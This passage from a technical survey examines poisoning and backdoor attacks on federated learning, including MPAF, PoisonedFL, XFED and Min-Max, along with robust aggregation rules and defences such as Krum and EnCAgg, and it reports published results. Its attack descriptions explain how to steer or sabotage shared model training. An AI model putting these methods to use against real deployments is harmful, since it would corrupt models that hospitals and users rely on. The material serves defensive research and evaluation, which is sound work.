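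Dividing the model's movement by $B$ does not give the learning rate when the optimiser is adaptive, as Adam is. Adaptive optimisers divide the change in each parameter by a running measure of how large its recent changes have been. A huge update also increases this measure, so the model moves by a similar, limited amount whether the participant sends a thousand or a million.

### Feedback on a single update

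A participant often needs to know only whether its last update had an effect, which is easier to find out than the aggregation rule. *3DFed* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2023) and *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) both show that an attacker can use the returned model as feedback on whether the server accepted its update. A server that hides its acceptance decisions therefore still reveals some of them through the model.

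None of this requires the attacker to identify the rule. The attacker that McGaughey and colleagues study sees neither the rule nor any honest update. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) also rules out communication between compromised participants. Each compromised participant uses only the sequence of global models it has received to estimate how large a change it can make. This estimate describes how honest updates usually behave, which may be enough for an attack, but it doesn't show whether the server uses a median, a filter or something else.

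Honest participants can use the same feedback to check on the server. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, propose this for groups of organisations that rely on an outside server, which might leave out some updates to save effort or to favour a rival. In each round, one secretly chosen participant adds a harmless backdoor to its update. The participant puts a 2 × 2 pixel patch on some of its training pictures, trains the model to give them a label of its choice, and amplifies this part of the update so that it survives averaging. If the returned model gives enough of the marked pictures the chosen label, the participant concludes that the server included its update. Later training soon erases the backdoor.

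The server doesn't know whose turn it is to check, so it can't be sure of including the checker's update when it drops others. If it leaves out a random tenth of the participants each round, it has a 10% chance of leaving out that round's checker. If the rounds are independent, the chance of leaving out a checker at least once in 100 rounds is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. Qin and colleagues report a detection probability of 99.99% over 100 rounds of omission. They also found the method over 1,000 times faster than cryptographic alternatives on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network.

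This check is good at catching a server that cheats persistently but can easily miss a single omission. It also tests only whether the update had a noticeable effect, so a server that slightly reduced the update's weight might still pass. An honest server might fail if it used a robust aggregation rule, since such rules exist partly to suppress amplified updates like this one.

### How would the model differ without one participant?

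Knowing what happened in each round doesn't tell a participant how much it has affected the model overall. Its update changes the model from which everyone starts the next round, so it also affects what the others send later. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, define a measure that includes these indirect effects, called Fed-Influence. It is the difference between the global model that would have resulted if participant $c$ had never taken part, $G_t^{-c}$, and the actual one:

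$$\epsilon_t^{-c} = G_t^{-c} - G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the model at the end of round $t$. Without participant A, the server in the first round of the example would have averaged B's 1.8 and C's 2.5 with weights of one third and two thirds, which gives 2.267 instead of 2.3. A's Fed-Influence after that round is therefore −0.033. This is smaller in size than the 0.06 that A contributed to the sum, because B and C would have had larger weights without A.

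After many rounds, the only way to get the exact value is to train the whole model again without the participant. Xue and colleagues avoid this by updating an estimate each round:

$$\hat\epsilon_t^{-c} = M_t\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}^{-c} + \left(\bar G_t^{-c} - G_t\right)$$

The bracket is the direct effect of removing the participant from this round's average, where $\bar G_t^{-c}$ is the average of the remaining models. The other term carries the earlier influence forward. It estimates how much of the previous gap would remain after the other participants had trained from the slightly different starting point. The matrix $M_t$ does this with the curvature of their loss functions:

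$$M_t = \sum_{k \neq c} \beta_k \prod_{i=0}^{s-1} (I - rH_{k,i})$$

Here $\beta_k$ is participant $k$'s weight after $c$ is removed, $s$ is the number of training steps per round, $r$ is the participants' learning rate, and $H_{k,i}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $k$'s loss at step $i$. In the one-parameter example, suppose B and C each take one step in the second round and $rH$ is 0.2 for both. The factor is then 0.8, so A's −0.033 shrinks to −0.027. The server adds to this the direct effect of removing A from the second round. If A skips that round, the direct effect is zero but the −0.027 remains.

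The estimate relies on a linear approximation. Xue and colleagues assume that the loss functions are twice differentiable and that both their curvature and the true influence are bounded. Even then, the error depends on whether training shrinks or enlarges small differences between models. If training shrinks them, the error stays bounded. If it leaves them unchanged, the error bound grows steadily with the number of rounds. If it enlarges them, as it usually does for neural networks, the bound grows exponentially. In one test, the estimate for a single layer reached a norm of about $10^{11}$ by round 200.

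The researchers stop carrying influence forward from earlier rounds in any layer where it starts to grow. If they did this for every layer, the estimated influence would be zero for everyone who sat out the latest round, which is 95 participants if the server picks 5 out of 100. They also approximate the curvature matrices from samples of the participants' gradients instead of calculating them in full.

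To test the method, they retrained models without individual participants and compared the actual and estimated changes in the model's loss. The correlation was 0.99 for a simple model on synthetic data. On FEMNIST, a handwritten-character dataset, it was 0.80 for a simplified network trained on similar data from 50 participants, and 0.62 for a more realistic network with 100 participants whose data differed. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation between participants, so the estimate is better suited to finding groups of helpful or harmful participants than to measuring one participant precisely. In the most difficult test, removing the 5% of participants with the least helpful estimated influence at round 1,500 raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%.

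A participant can calculate part of its Fed-Influence on its own. If it knows its weight and that the server uses averaging, it can remove its own model from the latest average and rescale the rest. For A, this is (2.3 − 0.1 × 2.6) / 0.9 = 2.267, which gives the direct effect of −0.033. It can't calculate the part carried forward from earlier rounds, because that depends on the curvature of the other participants' losses on their private data. In the design by Xue and colleagues, the participants upload sampled gradients and the server does the calculation, since only it holds the running estimate. The server also needs the individual models, which secure aggregation would hide. A participant that wants to know its overall influence therefore has to rely on the same server whose work it can't check.

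## Do robust aggregation rules limit influence, and does keeping the rule secret help?

Unlike a plain average, a robust aggregation rule limits how far one participant can move the global model in a round. But the limit grows with the differences between honest updates, and an attacker who stays within it can push in the same direction round after round. In published tests, attackers who control about a fifth of the participants often seriously damage models trained with such rules. Hiding the rule from them usually makes only a small difference.

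### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values. For the trimmed mean, the server instead drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it in the same paper that proved a plain average sets no limit on influence. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are attackers and gives each update a score:

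$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server adopts only the update with the lowest score. In a variant called Multi-Krum, it picks several updates this way and averages them.

Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, and an attacker sends 100. The honest average is 1.0. The plain mean of all six values is 17.5, while the median is 1.05. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest values is also 1.05. Krum scores each value by adding up its squared distances to the three nearest other values, and the server picks a value with the lowest score. The attacker's value scores over 29,000, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, so the server picks one of those three.

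These rules work only if attackers are a minority. If five attackers sent 100, the median of the ten values would be 50.6. Some rules need a larger honest majority. Krum's guarantee requires $f$ to be less than $(n-2)/2$. Bulyan, which selects updates as Krum does and then trims each parameter, needs at least $4f + 3$ participants, so a group of hospitals would need at least seven members for the guarantee to cover a single attacker.

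Robust rules also discard useful information when nobody attacks. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several rules with 20 honest participants on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy and the trimmed mean 81.2%, but Krum reached 73.5% and the median 62.1%.

### An attacker inside the honest range

In the example, an attacker gains nothing by sending 100 instead of 1.2 when the rule is the median, because any value of 1.1 or more gives the same median. Sending 1.2 also doesn't look unusual, and it gets the attacker a better result if the rule is Krum.

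| Attacker sends | Plain mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Against this cautious attacker, all three robust rules do worse than the plain mean. With Krum, the attacker can influence the result without having its own update selected. Sending 1.2 gives the honest update of 1.1 an extra close neighbour, which is enough to make Krum select 1.1.

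The size of the shift depends on how much the honest values differ. If they were 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, five times as far apart, the attacker could move the median by 0.25 instead of 0.05. The attacker can also repeat the push every round. Honest participants partly correct for this because they start the next round from the shifted model and their training pulls it back. The outcome therefore depends on which side pushes harder and more consistently.

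Fang and colleagues note that a single parameter can have a large effect on the distance between whole updates, which is a further weakness of rules that measure this distance. Suppose honest updates differ from one another by 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between two of them is $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 10$. If an attacker copies an honest update but changes one parameter by 10, the result is no further from the original than another honest update is, although that parameter is off by a thousand times the usual amount. Bulyan's second step trims each parameter to prevent this.

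### Why differing data set a floor on the error

If participants' data differ, no rule can completely remove an attacker's influence using the updates alone. Suppose five hospitals, one of them dishonest, send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the dishonest hospital sent the 1, the honest average is 0. If the 1 came from an honest hospital that treats a rare disease, and the dishonest one sent a 0, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer, which must differ from the honest average by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases.

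The same argument works for any number of participants. If a share $\delta$ of them are dishonest, and an equally large honest group differs from the rest by $\zeta$, the error in the worse case is at least

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta}{2(1-\delta)}$$

If a fifth of the participants are dishonest, this is an eighth of the difference between the groups. Collecting more data at each hospital doesn't help, because the hospitals really do have different patients.

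The best-known guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean assume that everyone's data come from the same distribution. For the trimmed mean, the error is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n\sqrt{l}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,l}}$$

where $l$ is the number of training examples each participant holds. This bound shrinks towards zero as $l$ grows, because honest updates become more and more alike. It also requires a strongly convex problem, meaning one with a single, well-defined best solution, which neural networks don't have. Fang and colleagues add that the bound leaves out constant factors, so it can hold while an attack still ruins a model in practice.

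When Fang and colleagues made participants' MNIST data less alike, the error rate generally rose both with and without an attack, although it fluctuated for their attacks on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found in their 2021 paper *Manipulating the Byzantine* that every attack they tried did more damage as the data became more varied.

Robust rules also take influence away from honest participants whose data differ from everyone else's. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 0, so an honest hospital that sends the 1 contributes nothing to this parameter. If its patients' data keep producing updates in a direction that no other participant's data do, the hospital will never influence the parameter.

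### Attacks built for a particular rule

Fang and colleagues made the first systematic study of attacks on robust rules in 2019. Their attackers estimate whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then push it the other way. They send values near or beyond the edge of the honest range to attack the median and the trimmed mean. Against Krum, they send nearly identical updates, so that each has close neighbours and scores well.

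In the main tests, 20 of 100 participants were attackers. The table gives the error rate of a simple model (logistic regression) on MNIST. In the third column, the attackers knew the rule but had to estimate everyone else's updates from their own honest training. In the last column, they also knew all the updates.

| Rule | No attack | Rule known | Rule and all updates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
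| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 29% |

Krum was by far the weakest rule, probably because the server adopts a single update in full. Attackers who couldn't see the other updates still guessed the direction of most parameters correctly, including 76% of them in a test with the trimmed mean and a neural network.

The researchers also tested attackers who guessed the rule wrongly, again without seeing the other updates. Against Krum, the attack built for the trimmed mean left the error rate at 14%, while the attack built for Krum raised it to 70%. Against the trimmed mean, the attack built for Krum raised the error rate from 12% to 15%, while the attack built for the trimmed mean raised it to 25%.

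These figures may make secrecy look like a stronger defence than it is, because the attackers had put all their effort into one rule. An attacker who doesn't know the rule would do better to design an attack that works tolerably well against all the likely ones.

### Attacks built for an unknown rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two such attacks. They observed that robust rules tend to remove or weaken updates that lie far from the rest, so a malicious update that is about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another should get past most rules.

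Both attacks start from an estimate of the average honest update and move away from it in a harmful direction, as far as a limit allows. In Min-Max, the malicious update can be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances from the honest updates can be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update. In the one-parameter example, both limits allow an attacker who wants to lower the parameter to send an update as low as 0.8, the lowest honest value. With many parameters, Min-Sum generally keeps the update closer to the average than Min-Max does.

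An attack can do harm even when its updates stay close to honest ones. The attackers' deviations add up because they are all in the same direction, whereas honest updates deviate from their average in different directions, so their deviations largely cancel out.

The researchers compared attackers who knew the aggregation rule, the other participants' updates, both, or neither. Their new attacks, each designed for a specific rule, were much stronger than those of Fang and colleagues. They also tested an older attack called LIE ("a little is enough"), which doesn't require knowledge of the rule. LIE shifts each parameter of the average honest update by a small multiple of that parameter's standard deviation.

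In the main experiments, a fifth of the participants were attackers. The tasks were CIFAR-10 with two neural networks, MNIST, FEMNIST, and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over these five tasks and five aggregation rules: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median.

| Attack | Rule | Others' updates known | Others' updates hidden |
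|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the server's rule | known | 33.8 | 28.7 |
| Min-Sum | hidden | 27.0 | 26.0 |
| Min-Max | hidden | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | known | 14.4 | 12.4 |
| LIE | hidden | 14.6 | 12.3 |

When the attackers couldn't see the others' updates, hiding the rule from them reduced the loss of accuracy by about 3 points. Using a better attack mattered far more than knowing the rule, since both new blind attacks did about twice as much damage as the older attack that used the rule. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the researchers attribute one odd difference of 3.9 points to chance, so the 3-point gap is only a rough estimate.

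Hiding the updates reduced the damage from the rule-specific attacks by 5 points on average. Most of that reduction came from FEMNIST, where each participant holds one person's handwriting and honest updates differ most. With Krum on FEMNIST, these attacks did 30.0 points of damage when the attackers could see the other updates and 2.9 points when they couldn't. On the other four tasks, hiding the updates reduced the damage by an average of 3 points.

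### When hiding the rule matters more

Keeping the rule secret forces an attacker to choose an attack without knowing which one works best against it, and the wrong choice does noticeably less damage. When the attacker also couldn't see other participants' updates, Min-Max reduced accuracy under Krum by an average of 17 points, compared with 30 for Min-Sum. Against the trimmed mean, Min-Max reduced it by 27 points and Min-Sum by 19.

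Secrecy also helps more if a rule has an unusual weakness. Adaptive federated averaging discards updates whose direction differs too much from the average. On CIFAR-10 with one of the networks, it lost 46.8 points to an attacker who knew the rule and at most 22.2 to one who did not.

The biggest difference involved a defence that Fang and colleagues had proposed. The server tests the model with and without each update on a small set of examples it holds, then rejects the updates that do the most harm. In their own tests with MNIST, a version of this defence brought the trimmed mean's error rate under attack down from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack.

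Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that an attacker can defeat this test with enormous updates. If the server uses a robust rule to make the comparison, the rule already removes such updates, so leaving one out changes nothing. They therefore look as harmless as honest updates, and some get through. On Purchase, an attacker who knew about this weakness lowered the model's accuracy by 89.2 points, while the blind attacks lowered it by at most 8.5. Fang and colleagues intended the server to apply the trimmed mean again to the updates that passed, which ought to remove enormous values, so the defence as they designed it may not fail this way.

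In such cases, secrecy helps only until an attacker thinks of the right attack. It also prevents honest participants from checking whether the server applied the rule, unless the server can prove it in some other way.

*OBLIVION* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a method for strengthening existing attacks, also helps measure how much secrecy protects against attack, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule. It concentrates the harmful change on the parameters that matter most for accuracy and smooths the malicious updates over several rounds so that they depend less on any single round. The paper applies the method to LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum and tests the strengthened attacks against four robust rules. Each round had 30 participants, and the attacker controlled a fifth of all participants.

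The method made the attacks stronger against every rule on all three datasets. The average extra accuracy loss across the four rules ranged from 3.5 points, for LIE on CIFAR-10, to 19.5 points, for LIE on FEMNIST. With Multi-Krum, the method reduced accuracy under LIE on FEMNIST from 69.0% to 29.8%, but reduced accuracy under Min-Max on CIFAR-10 only from 59.2% to 59.0%.

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule could tune the method to it. On Purchase, with Min-Max as the underlying attack, concentrating on 30% of the parameters worked better against Multi-Krum, reducing the model's accuracy to 50.1%, compared with 58.0% when concentrating on 10%. Against the median, 10% worked better, reducing accuracy to 22.3%, compared with 24.7% for 30%. An attacker who doesn't know the rule could therefore choose the less effective percentage, which would leave accuracy about 8 points higher against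 Multi-Krum or about 2 points higher against the median.

### Fake participants who see only the global model

The attackers in these tests use their own honest data to estimate what the other participants will send. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) removes that advantage too. Its attacker adds fake participants to the federation, for example by simulating many phones on one computer. The fake participants have no training data and no information beyond the global model they receive.

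The attacker picks a bad model, such as one with random parameters, and always tries to drag the global model towards it. If $W$ is the bad model and $G_t$ the current global model, each fake participant sends

$$\Delta = \lambda\,(W - G_t)$$

This is the same arithmetic as model replacement, except that the target model is useless and the attacker guesses the scaling factor $\lambda$. In most tests, $\lambda$ was a million, but its exact value hardly mattered as long as it was at least 1.

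With 1,000 genuine participants and plain averaging, 10 fake ones were enough to reduce the model to guessing. The trimmed mean was more robust, but on Purchase it still lost 32 points to 100 fakes and 49 to 250. Under two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the global model's latest change, it lost at most 4 points to 100 fakes. Cao and Gong suspect that these attacks failed because they pushed in different directions in different rounds, so their effects cancelled out.

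Capping the length of the updates helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, the model was 85% accurate with no attack and no cap. With 100 fakes, it was 68% accurate under the best cap the researchers found. A looser cap let in more of the attack, while a tighter one also shortened honest updates so much that the model learned less.

### Pushing in one direction for the whole of training

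Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often attacks reverse the direction in which they push a parameter from one round to the next. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the MPAF attack always reversed its push on more than 35% of the parameters. The attack by Fang and colleagues reversed only about 10% in roughly the first thousand rounds, when it did a lot of damage. Later it reversed more than 40%, and the model recovered.

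Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this. At the start, the attacker decides at random whether to push each parameter up or down, and largely sticks to that choice throughout training. Moving a trained model far enough in a random direction ruins it. A robust rule may shrink the push in each round, but the smaller pushes still add up over many rounds.

The attacker also has to avoid pushing so hard that the server rejects its updates. It checks for this by watching how the global model changes. If the server had rejected all its updates, the model's changes would match the attacker's random directions for about half the parameters. With a million parameters, the match would rarely exceed 50.12% by chance, so the attacker can infer from a higher match that its updates are having an effect. If the match is no higher, it pushes less hard. This test works just as well when the server keeps its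 rule secret.

The experiments had 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, with a tenth taking part in each round. The table gives error rates on MNIST. The second column shows the highest rate any of five older attacks achieved, even though those attackers could see every honest update and two of them also knew the aggregation rule. An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Rule | No attack | Best of five informed attacks | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
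|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm bound | 2.3% | 6.9% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 88.6% |

In FLTrust, the server trains an update on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to participants' updates that resemble its own. In FLAME, the server groups similar updates and filters out the rest.

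If these results are typical, hiding both the rule and the updates helps little, because an attacker who knew neither did far more damage than attackers who knew a great deal. There were exceptions on Purchase, where the attack by Fang and colleagues raised the trimmed mean's error rate to 70.0%, compared with 53.9% for PoisonedFL, and FLAME limited PoisonedFL to an error rate of 28.1%.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

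The results for PoisonedFL look less typical after later tests by Mouri and colleagues, who compared it with XFED. They also gave attackers a fifth of the participants, or added the same percentage of fake ones. With Multi-Krum on MNIST, the model lost only 4.7 points under PoisonedFL, whereas Xie and colleagues had reported a loss of 73. On CIFAR-10, the two papers roughly agree about the trimmed mean, with losses of 51 and 55 points, but not about Multi-Krum, with losses of 3 and 55.

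Differences in the set-ups may explain this. The later tests trained on CIFAR-10 for only 255 rounds, which gives a slow-building attack less time to work. Most of the datasets were divided so that participants had similar data, which makes honest updates more alike and leaves attackers less room to deviate from them. The networks and the number of participants differed too. In any case, a claim that an attack "breaks" a rule is about a particular set-up.

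In XFED, each compromised participant works alone. It trains honestly, computes the direction that would undo its own update, and moves its update that way. When participants have similar data, their honest updates are also similar, so attackers who each reverse their own would push in roughly the same direction without coordinating. That probably makes the attack easier in most of these tests than it would be if participants' data differed widely.

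On MNIST, XFED did moderate damage to the older rules. The median lost 12.2 points, Multi-Krum 12.5 and the trimmed mean 15.2. Several newer defences lost far more, including the filters FLAME (79.2 points) and SignGuard (81.2). FLTrust lost only 7.4.

The same tests included an attacker who knew the rule and could also use the honest updates of all the compromised participants. With the attack by Fang and colleagues, this attacker lowered accuracy by 14.3 points under the median, 11.9 under Multi-Krum and 21.3 under the trimmed mean. The average loss was 2.5 points larger than with XFED, which is close to the gap in the tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

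In most of these experiments, the attacker controls about a fifth of the participants. Whether anyone could control that many phones is disputed, but one dishonest hospital in a group of five makes up that fraction by itself.

### Better filters and trusted references

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer along with their attacks. Attackers have to push in a common direction to have much effect, so the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update lies along it, and removes those furthest from the average. Because this takes too much computation for a full neural network, the server repeats it on random samples of the parameters and keeps only the updates that pass every time.

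With one network on CIFAR-10, the largest loss caused by any tested attack was 6.1 points under this defence, compared with 36.8 under the best existing rule. With the other network, the losses were 6.3 and 32.5 points. The most damaging attack was a new one designed specifically for this defence. On FEMNIST, the defence gave substantially better protection only if the attacker couldn't see the honest updates. The server also has to estimate the number of attackers to decide how many updates to remove.

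Since PoisonedFL keeps pushing in the same direction, a server could look for participants whose updates are suspiciously consistent from round to round. Xie and colleagues tried this and report that a slightly modified attack got around the check while losing little of its effect. The check also requires the server to follow individual participants over time, which is difficult with phones that may take part only once.

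Other defences give the server information beyond the updates. The argument behind the error floor then no longer applies, because the server has evidence about which unusual updates are honest. FLTrust uses the server's own data for this. It was the most reliable defence in the XFED tests but failed almost completely against PoisonedFL in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Mouri and colleagues object that holding such data on the server goes against a basic principle of federated learning. The data also have to resemble the participants' data, which is hard to ensure if the server can't see the participants' data.

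*EnCAgg*, the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses known honest participants instead of a dataset. The server must be sure of at least two. It works in several steps:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and plots each update as a point on that plane.
2. It uses the distances between the known honest points to decide how close two points must be to belong together.
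3. It groups the points and keeps the group that contains, or lies nearest to, the known honest ones. It also keeps isolated points for the moment.
4. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group, which can link it to isolated honest points nearby.
5. The server groups the points again, discards the artificial ones and everything outside the honest group, and averages the full updates that remain.

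Because the server has a reference, it doesn't need an honest majority. The experiments testing this used 20 participants on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50 on a news recommendation task. The attackers could behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Min-Max attack. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 82.0% and *EnCAgg* 81.6%.

| Rule | 10% attackers | 60% attackers |
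|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.3% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 17.1% |
| Median | 32.6% | 17.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 38.2% | 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 53.4% | 19.0% |
| *EnCAgg* | 80.6% | 80.4% |

The comparison at 60% is somewhat unfair because nobody expects the median, the trimmed mean or Krum to work when most participants are attackers. The results at 10% are more informative. Attackers controlling just two of the 20 participants halved the accuracy of a model trained with the median.

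The researchers also tested an attacker who knew exactly how *EnCAgg* works and could see the honest updates. The server groups the updates on a plane, so an attacker can try to match the honest updates there and hide its harmful changes in all the other directions. But it can't make too large a change in any one direction, because that direction would then become one of the two the server uses. *EnCAgg* kept an accuracy of 97.5% when 10% of participants were attackers and 94.7% when 60% were.

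This is better evidence than a test with standard attacks only, but the attack was evidently not strong, because plain averaging, which a single attacker can manipulate at will, still reached 95.5% when 10% of participants were attackers. A better attack on *EnCAgg* may exist, and the standard attacks tested did not include PoisonedFL or XFED.

The method also depends on the choice of known honest participants. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for two of its members, and a phone company could run some devices of its own. But the server accepts other updates according to how close they are to the reference participants' updates. An honest hospital whose patients differ too much from those of the reference hospitals could lose its influence on the model, as it could with the median.

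## How much of this threat remains under realistic conditions?

An attacker who targets a model trained on millions of phones rarely controls enough of them to carry out the attacks demonstrated in the laboratory, and capping the length of updates prevents most of the untargeted damage that remains. Neither protection helps much in a group of five hospitals, where one dishonest member makes up 20% of the participants and takes part in every round.

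### Attackers in the laboratory and in deployments

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) is the main sceptical study. It compares the assumptions in earlier work on untargeted poisoning with what its four authors, two of whom worked at Google, considered realistic for phones.

| | Earlier studies | Realistic for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 to 100 | a thousand to ten billion |
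| Taking part in one round | all | a small fraction |
| Compromised | 20% to 50% | up to 0.1% for data poisoning, 0.01% for model poisoning |

The realistic percentages come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are informed guesses rather than counts of infected phones. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone's software.

The argument for such low numbers is mostly about cost. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. These would cost over $6 billion at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes in the training software. Someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead.

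The argument is weaker for small populations. Google trains separate Gboard models for each language and region, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these populations range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. In the smallest, 0.01% is 80 phones, which would cost $2,000 at the same price, and 1% is 8,000 phones, which would cost $200,000. Engineering would add to the cost, but the price of the phones alone wouldn't rule out such an attack.

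Researchers still use the older assumptions. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests its attack with 50 participants, of whom 5% to 20% are malicious. Research on defences has the opposite bias, because easy tests make a defence look good. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a dataset on which models are hard to damage, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

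### How often does the server pick a compromised phone?

Suppose an attacker controls 100 phones out of a million, and the server picks 1,000 phones at random for each round. The average number of compromised phones in a round is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1$$

If 0.01% of phones are compromised and each round samples 1,000 phones at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised phone is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000}$, or about 9.5%. Only about one round in 200 includes two or more. Each compromised phone that takes part sends 0.1% of that round's updates.

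When a server picks only a small share of participants each round, attacks that need several accomplices in the same round, or the same participant in consecutive rounds, become very unlikely. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* gives two examples in which the server picks 10 of 100 participants. The chance that it picks a particular participant in five given rounds is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. An attacker who wants at least four accomplices in 99% of rounds would need to control about 70 of the 100 participants.

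An attack that needs only one successful round still has many chances. In 3,000 rounds of the million-phone example, about 285 would contain a compromised phone. Larger rounds give the attacker more chances. Xu and colleagues usually required 6,500 devices per round. If 0.01% of devices were compromised, a round of that size would contain an average of 0.65 compromised devices, and almost half of all rounds would contain at least one.

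Real selection isn't uniformly random either. An attacker could probably get phones picked more often by keeping them plugged in and on wi-fi, which makes them eligible. Google also uses a timer that keeps a phone from taking part again too soon. With a 24-hour timer, each phone training the model for Spanish in Spain went at least 313 rounds between turns. The timer runs on the phone, though, so altered software might bypass it.

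### The case that the threat is small

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning and model poisoning with randomly selected participants whose data differed. In data poisoning, the attacker swapped labels and used up to 50,000 poisoned examples per participant. In model poisoning, the attacker trained the model to make more errors and then enlarged the update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. The table gives the accuracy they report for plain averaging.

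| Dataset | Participants | Picked per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures, a loss of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, come from the paper's introduction. Its results section instead gives losses of about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

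Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the belief that a single attacker can stop it from working. But in their own description of the attack, the global model stops learning once the server picks a single compromised participant, which matches that belief.

The accuracy figures look good partly because the researchers recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so damage after that round didn't count. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of participants compromised and 50 picked per round, the first attacker would arrive after 200 rounds on average, when the model has had time to learn a good deal. That wait would fall to about ten rounds with 1,000 participants per round, and to about two with 6,500. The paper also reports that picking more participants strengthened model poisoning against plain averaging.

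The results for servers with some protection are more convincing. With a norm bound, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point at the realistic percentages of compromised participants. Even when 1% were compromised, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in most tests. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points with the norm bound.

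The norm bound also takes little computation. The server checks each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 updates. Limiting how much data each participant may use worked well against data poisoning. For FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, data poisoning had a negligible effect when up to 1% of participants were compromised, even if each had 1,000 times as much data as an average honest participant.

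The study covers only untargeted poisoning, so it offers little evidence about backdoors. Its results are also consistent with the success of PoisonedFL, whose fake participants made up a sixth of the federation. A small loss of accuracy may still matter. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves argue that a fall from 85% to about 80% would be significant for a commercial service, and that the provider might never notice because it wouldn't know what accuracy it could have reached.

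### Re-tests of backdoors

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* re-tested six backdoor attacks with 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them malicious. Each round, the server picked 10 participants at random and combined their updates using federated averaging, with no defence. Participants had different data and computing power, and some lost their connection. The researchers measured each backdoor's average success over the last tenth of training and how much that success fluctuated, because a single final score can happen to be unusually high.

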